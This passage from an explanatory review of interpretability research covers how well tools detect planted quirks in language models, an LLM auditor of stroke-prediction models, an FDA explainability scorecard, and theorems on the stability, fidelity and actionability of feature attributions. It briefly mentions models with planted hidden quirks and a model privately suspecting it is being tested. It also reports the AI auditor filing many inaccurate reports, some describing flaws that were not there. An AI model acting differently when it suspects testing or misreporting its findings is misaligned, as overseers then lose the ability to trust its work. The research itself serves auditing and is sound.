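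The interpretability tools still did much better on some versions than on others. Quirks were often harder to find when the data that taught them was mixed into the model's normal training, and much harder when a model had learned them by imitating another model. A tool may therefore find most planted flaws partly because they were planted in an artificial way.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real conversations for surprising behaviour instead of planting it, then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

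They then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three tools that describe the target model's internal values. None of the tools helped predictors do better than they did with the conversation alone, across two target models and predictors from three companies. The cause and the behaviour usually both appeared in the tools' outputs, but the connection between them almost never did. For one tool, only 0.6% of the relevant outputs included a claim that one caused the other.

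Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to find because a planted quirk can make a model represent something that appears nowhere in the conversation, which a tool can flag as out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt. Their test is limited because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. Interpretability tools matter most for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested, and the test result is only indirect evidence about those questions.

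### An AI auditor and a short script

A program written for the task can be a hard baseline to beat. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes. They then made 24 flawed copies, each of which underestimated the risk for some group, reversed the effect of a known risk factor or contained an implausible jump. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could only query it for predictions.

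The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written to search for the three kinds of flaw, using a list of established risk factors, found all 24. The language model had no such list and had to devise its own search, but it was told to report problems of the same three kinds. So the study doesn't show how well either would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

An auditor who relied on the language model would have a lot of checking to do. The language model made 1,089 reports of problems that a program could check, about 11 per run. Of these, 60% failed the check, mostly because the jumps they described were real but small. Fifteen percent of the 1,089 reports described something that was not in the model under examination at all.

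High fidelity also did not ensure that the relationships GPT-6 Astra found were real. Its surrogate models matched the originals with an average R² of 0.976. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, of the kind that might interest a medical researcher. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. A prediction model learns some noise along with real patterns, so a faithful description of the model includes that noise. Checking the relationships against the training data beforehand raised the share that held to 33%, about the same as for a standard statistical search (30%).

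### Four criteria for medical devices

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have proposed reporting this kind of evidence on a scorecard for each explanation method in a medical device (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Explainability*). The scorecard has four criteria: consistency (their word for stability), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what experts identify as important or what is already known to be important, and usefulness is the explanation's effect on how well people do their task.

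The card would also list the intended users, the task and the situations where the method is known to fail. It is a proposal for discussion, not an FDA requirement.

Lago and colleagues tested two kinds of heat map for a program that detects breast lesions, using 150 artificial mammograms. The heat maps changed noticeably with the X-ray dose and the rotation of the image, while the program's accuracy stayed stable. One method matched the lesions' locations much better than the other. They applied only the first three criteria, so their example doesn't show whether either heat map would help a radiologist.

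A card that doesn't report results for usefulness could be misleading, because whether an explanation helps can depend on presentation alone. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which people took 140% longer to process a detailed type of visual explanation than an ordinary heat map. Adding interactive arrows to the detailed version cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%. They also cite evidence that deliberately wrong computer markings made people worse at reading medical images.

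### Grading research by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability researchers to run such comparisons routinely. Their two scales for grading a proposed action are concreteness (how precise it is) and validation (how well tested it is).

Suppose a researcher discovers that the bank's model splits its weight arbitrarily between two identical debt columns. Recommending that the bank merge the columns and retrain is concrete, and it is also validated if the researcher makes the change and shows that the main reasons given for applicants' results become steadier without any loss of accuracy. Writing that the discovery "could inform work on fairness" is neither concrete nor validated.

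Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". If a method is meant to change a language model's behaviour, they would compare it with prompting (instructing the model) and fine-tuning (training it a little more). In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, both often steered models better than interpretability methods did. A method should also work on other models and leave unrelated abilities intact.

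Some research already shows explanations helping people do better. In one study, researchers identified the demonstrations that were harming a robot's training, removed them and matched the best existing results with a third of the original data. In another, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

David Bau, an interpretability researcher, argued against this standard in a 2025 essay, *In Defense of Curiosity*, saying that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues supply some of the best evidence for his view. A 2021 paper described part of a language model as a kind of memory that looks up stored facts, without recommending any particular use. Other researchers later built on it to edit what models had learned. Research on induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier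 in a text, influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. A reviewer who demanded a tested application might have rejected both pieces of research.

These are selected successes, though, and the argument would be stronger with a count of the curiosity-driven findings that never proved useful. Orgad and colleagues accept such research but want the field to track what comes of it, and Bau's argument gives no reason to oppose that. Uncertainty about future uses is a good reason to fund a study of induction heads, but it doesn't justify a hospital telling its radiologists that a heat map helps them before testing how well they perform with and without it.

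## Can one explanation be stable, actionable and true to the model at once?

For the bank's original formula, 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1, one explanation can be stable, actionable and true to the model. The weights 2 and −3 describe the formula exactly and are the same for every applicant, and the refused applicant can use them to work out that an income of 3.5 would be enough. Conflicts arise when the model is not a weighted sum, because the effect of a change then depends on the person's starting values.

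### The explanation that never changes

Suppose a second lender uses the same formula but tells every applicant that the weights are −3 for income and 2 for debt. Neither lender's explanation ever changes, so both get the best possible stability score. The first lender's explanation is exactly right, but the second's implies that people should earn less and borrow more. When Yeh and colleagues introduced maximum sensitivity, they acknowledged that a constant explanation minimises it, even if the explanation is nonsense.

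If a model is curved, an explanation that stays the same for every input is wrong somewhere. For example, if the score is x², its slope is 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3, and no single number matches both. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) measures fidelity as closeness to the slope. By that measure, an explanation can be perfectly stable and perfectly faithful only if the model's slope is the same everywhere.

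### Moderate smoothing can improve both

Explanations can sometimes be made more stable without losing fidelity. A small change to the input can change a model's gradients much more than its output. Yeh and colleagues proved that an explanation far more sensitive than its model must have high infidelity (large errors in the score changes it predicts) at some nearby input. SmoothGrad can remove some of this excess sensitivity by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input.

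For example, in the bank's formula with a ripple from an earlier section, the slope for income is 5 at some incomes, although the score rises by only about 2 per unit over longer distances. If an applicant at such a point loses 0.5 units of income, the gradient predicts that her score will fall by 2.5 points. It actually falls by about 1, so the squared error is about 2.3. SmoothGrad's steadier slope of about 2 predicts the fall almost exactly.

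Yeh and colleagues also proved when smoothing is guaranteed to help:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original explanations nearby

C₁ is small if the model's responses vary little across the neighbourhood compared with the explanations' errors. C₂ is at most 1 and is small if the errors of neighbouring explanations cancel out. With C₁ = 0.04 and C₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.83, so smoothing brings infidelity below the local average. The theorem as published allows C₁ up to 0.71, but the factor is negative above 0.25, so the proof works only below that value.

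In their experiments on handwritten digits, smoothing cut the infidelity of plain gradients from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, it improved stability but barely affected infidelity:

| Explanation | Maximum sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × input, smoothed | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 0.41 | 0.15 |
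| Explanation built to minimise infidelity | 1.33 | 0.04 |

The last explanation has the lowest infidelity by design, but it is the least stable in the table. On the digits, the same method was both the most stable and the most faithful, so whether stability and fidelity conflict depends on the model and the data.

### Too much smoothing

Suppose the bank subtracts an extra 2 points for each unit of debt above 2, as in an earlier example. For an applicant with a debt of 1, the slope is −3. SmoothGrad with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 returns almost exactly −3. With a standard deviation of 2, nearly a third of the noisy copies have debts above 2, where the slope is −5, so the average becomes −3.6. A similar share have negative debts, which no applicant has. The explanation is now steadier across applicants but overstates how much a little more debt would lower this applicant's score.

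Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits when they widened the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2. Sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first, then gradually rose. Subhash and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bansal and colleagues in which averaging explanations over a region sharply reduced fidelity.

More smoothing may not increase stability. For a score of x³, the slope is 3x², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation σ gives 3x² + 3σ². Every explanation is too high by the same amount, so the differences between explanations don't change. This explains why Tadesse and colleagues lost fidelity without gaining any stability when they increased the noise on a cubic function.

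Changing the model can be more effective. When Yeh and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand altered inputs, SHAP's maximum sensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.23 and its infidelity fell from 1.20 to 0.14. Part of the drop in infidelity may only reflect smaller changes in the new model's score, because infidelity is measured in squared units of that score.

### Setting the balance openly

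SmoothGrad's noise level affects the balance between stability and fidelity in ways that are hard to predict. Tadesse and colleagues instead let the user set the balance directly, by choosing the explanations that minimise

fidelity weight × (squared distance from the slopes) + stability weight × (squared differences between explanations)

Suppose the slope for income is 1 for one applicant and 5 for a similar applicant. With a fidelity weight of 1, these are the best explanations for different stability weights:

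| Stability weight | Explanations | Difference between them | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.6 and 3.4 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Extremely large | 3 and 3 | 0 | 8 |

The last row is a constant explanation. The user can stop anywhere before it and knows what each step costs.

Tadesse and colleagues tested their method on simple functions with three features. For most of these functions, it was the only method that could produce the full range of best trade-offs. On an exponential function, changing the noise level of SmoothGrad or LIME sometimes made both stability and fidelity worse. Another method, which blends existing explanations, was limited by the quality of those explanations. A third, based on evolutionary search, did not let the user control which trade-offs it returned.

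A method that minimises these two errors should do well on tests that measure them. The tests on simple functions also gave every pair of inputs equal weight, so they penalised different explanations even when the inputs were very different. This is much stricter than requiring stability under small changes.

The right balance depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models better with high-fidelity explanations, even complex ones, but answered "what if" questions better with more stable explanations. A balance chosen for auditors may therefore be wrong for loan applicants.

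### Is stability evidence of fidelity?

Lee and colleagues argue that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. They call an explanation robust if it identifies the same mechanism across repeated runs and altered inputs. They expect robust explanations from different methods to agree on some findings, which researchers could then trust.

Robustness alone is not evidence of fidelity. The second lender's weights, −3 for income and 2 for debt, are the same in every run, for every input and after every retraining, but they are wrong.

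The argument is more plausible for methods whose output depends on the model. A check that replaces the model's weights with random numbers can establish this dependence, and the constant explanation fails it because it stays the same. If a method that passes makes incompatible claims about one decision in two runs, at least one of the claims is wrong. Agreement between runs rules out that kind of error, but a method can also repeat the same mistake every time. SmoothGrad is fairly stable, yet it ranked pixels no better than chance in the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues.

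Lee and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, and they also want an explanation to predict what the model will do in new conditions. That second requirement tests fidelity, and the second lender's weights would fail it if someone's income rose.

Calling reproducibility necessary is too strong if it means that explanations must stay the same after the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues proved that a ranking of correlated features that never changes between retrained models must either misdescribe some of those models or rank features as tied. It is fairer to require reproducibility when the model stays fixed.

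### When useful advice has to jump

Stability can also conflict with actionability. Fokkema and colleagues ask whether recourse-sensitive attributions, which point towards a successful change whenever one is within reach, can also be continuous, so that they never jump when the input changes by a tiny amount. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- Whether a person reaches the goal depends only on the model's scores before and after the change.
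- Some starting score does not satisfy the goal, but moving from it to some other score would.
- A person can move by at most a distance δ, and the possible inputs include a straight line longer than δ along which people can move.

For any goal and distance that meet these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The result holds whether people can change every feature, change only a few at once, or move only in certain directions. Continuity is a weak requirement, since an attribution that jumps exceeds any finite limit a tester could set on its Lipschitz ratio.

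The photograph check mentioned earlier gives a short proof in one dimension. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's, scaled so that the check accepts a photograph when x² is at least 1. The user can change x by at most 1.2.

1. At x = 0.5, the user can reach 1, which is 0.5 away, but not −1, which is 1.5 away. The advice must point up, so it is a positive number.
2. At x = −0.5, only −1 is within reach. The advice must point down, so it is negative.
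3. If the advice is continuous, it can't go from negative to positive without being zero somewhere in between.
4. At that point, x² is at most 0.25, so the check rejects the photograph. Either 1 or −1 is within reach, but advice of zero means changing nothing, which leaves the photograph rejected.

So no continuous advice works for everyone who has a way to succeed. For this model, SmoothGrad returns 2x, which is continuous but gives no direction at x = 0. The nearest counterfactual always works, but it jumps at x = 0. At x = 0.01 the advice is to increase x by 0.99, and at x = −0.01 it is to decrease x by 0.99. The advice changes by 1.98 while the input changes by 0.02, a Lipschitz ratio of 99.

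The conflict depends on how much users can change x. If they could change it by only 0.9, nobody whose x is within 0.1 of zero could reach an accepted photograph, so advice of zero would not hurt them. Advice equal to x would then be continuous and point everyone else in the right direction.

Fokkema and colleagues tried several methods on two rejected photographs. The gradient methods and one version of LIME gave usable directions for one of them. No method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, gave usable directions for the other, because every map was flat. Following a flat map means brightening or darkening the whole picture equally, which doesn't change its contrast.

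### Which models escape

The theorem guarantees that some models are problematic, but linear models are not. For the bank's linear formula, the nearest counterfactual raises the applicant's income by 0.15 and lowers her debt by 0.23. If her data shift slightly, this advice changes by no more than the data do.

More generally, Fokkema and colleagues proved that the nearest counterfactual is continuous if the approved inputs form a convex set and people face no other limits on what they can change. In a convex set, every point on the straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. The photograph check fails this condition because it accepts 1 and −1 but rejects 0.

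They expect the conflict in most models of any complexity, including neural networks, decision trees and linear models with an added squared feature. That is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show how many people the conflict would affect in a real model. If rejected photographs were spread evenly between −1 and 1, and measurements of x could be wrong by up to 0.01, the advice could reverse for about 1% of the photographs. In a model with many separate approved regions, the share could be much larger.

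The jump may also do little harm. Two users on either side of zero get opposite advice, but both succeed if they follow it. Someone who starts to lighten her face and then asks again is further from zero, so she is still told to lighten it. Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority over stability when recourse is the purpose, and this example supports them.

### Offering several options

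One way to avoid the jump is to offer the user several options, which Fokkema and colleagues suggest as a direction for further work. At x = 0.1, she would learn that she can raise x by 0.9 or lower it by 1.1. At x = −0.1, she could raise it by 1.1 or lower it by 0.9. The options change gradually with x, and the user chooses between them.

If the system hides every option more than 1.2 away, the list changes abruptly just above x = 0.2, where the downward option disappears. Showing every option with its distance avoids this and removes the need to estimate how far each person can move, but the list can become too long to use. For example, if a model rejects everything inside a circle, a person at the centre has infinitely many equally good options, one in each direction.

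Another remedy is to describe the change in different terms. "Increase the contrast between yourself and the background" is correct at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, because the score is a simple function of contrast but not of brightness. Fokkema and colleagues propose looking for features like this, in which the model becomes linear. The contrast instruction is stable and accurate, but only people who know how to increase the contrast can use it.

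### Accurate reasons that no one can change

Fidelity and actionability conflict when the main reason for a decision is beyond the person's control. One version of the bank's formula subtracts 4 points for each decade of age above 40. An applicant aged 55 with income 3.5 and debt 1 scores −3, and the bank refuses him. An approved 40-year-old with income 4 and debt 1 scores 4. Age accounts for 6 of the 7 points between them, and income for 1.

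The applicant's age is the main reason for the model's decision, but he can't change it. He may be able to act on another accurate explanation, that an income of 5 would have been enough. If the bank gave only that explanation, it would hide how heavily the model weighs his age, which an auditor would want to know and he might too. The bank can give both explanations without contradiction because they answer different questions.

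If he can't make a change that large, an accurate explanation offers no recourse, but it may save him from spending a year on a smaller change that would not work.

### What SHAP can't reveal about nearby changes

An attribution can also be accurate and still give no reliable indication of what to change, even when the person can change everything. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the reference inputs. A linear method, when a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were explained alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe the result as a proof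 that the two properties can't coexist.)

Here are three models that use only income, for an applicant with income 3 and a reference income of 4. With a single feature, completeness means that income's attribution must equal the applicant's score minus the reference score:

| Model | Score at 3 | Score at 3.3 | Score at 4 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.4 | 1 | −2 |
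| B | −1 | −1.6 | 1 | −2 |
| C | −1 | −0.4 | −3 | 2 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but a small rise in income helps the applicant in A and hurts her in B. Models A and C behave identically for applicants similar to her, but their attributions have opposite signs. Each attribution is a correct comparison with the reference, so it is perfectly faithful in that sense, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if she earned slightly more.

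The general proof changes the model only outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and can produce any desired attribution this way. In the worst case, someone who sees only the attribution can therefore do no better than guess how the model behaves near the applicant. If a rule for reading SHAP values concludes "more income helps" with at least 90% probability for every model in which that is true, there are models in which more income hurts and the rule is right at most about 10% of the time. The same limit applies when the question is whether a feature matters at all near the input, such as when a developer checks whether a watermark affects a diagnosis.

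### How far the result reaches

The theorem assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood and that the model could have the necessary bends, as neural networks can, so it does not apply to models known to be linear. It also concerns the worst case, and a trained network may rarely behave like model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages. In one family of models, the score is a × xⁿ − x, where n is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and a is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the reference inputs is between ½ and 1, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

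That condition is not enough. For n = 2, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time if the reference is always 0.8, but about 31% of the time if it is 0.8 or −0.8 equally often. The average of x² is 0.64 in both cases, so the claim needs a further condition, such as reference values that average 0. The example still shows that the reference can strongly affect whether an attribution is a useful guide.

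Their experiments are better evidence about trained networks. They used eight standard datasets of tables and images, trained ten networks on each and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted little better than chance whether raising a feature would raise the score, or whether the feature mattered. On simple tables, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every method performed close to chance, though the features there were single pixels, and few users need to know what one pixel does.

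For a small enough change, the gradient is reliable but SHAP is not. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. One run with income 3.3 is enough to tell model A from model B. A bank can easily test one feature this way, but trying 20 values for each of ten features in every combination would take about 10 trillion runs. An applicant usually can't run the model, so she depends on the bank to do it.

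Another approach is to give attributions to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for group attributions. Grouping would help with the earlier refusal notice, which left out credit history and utilization because they split the attribution for their joint effect. As a group, they would score 4 and rank above delinquency, which scored 3, so the applicant would learn that it was worth paying down her credit card balance. But the lender would first have to discover that the two factors work together.
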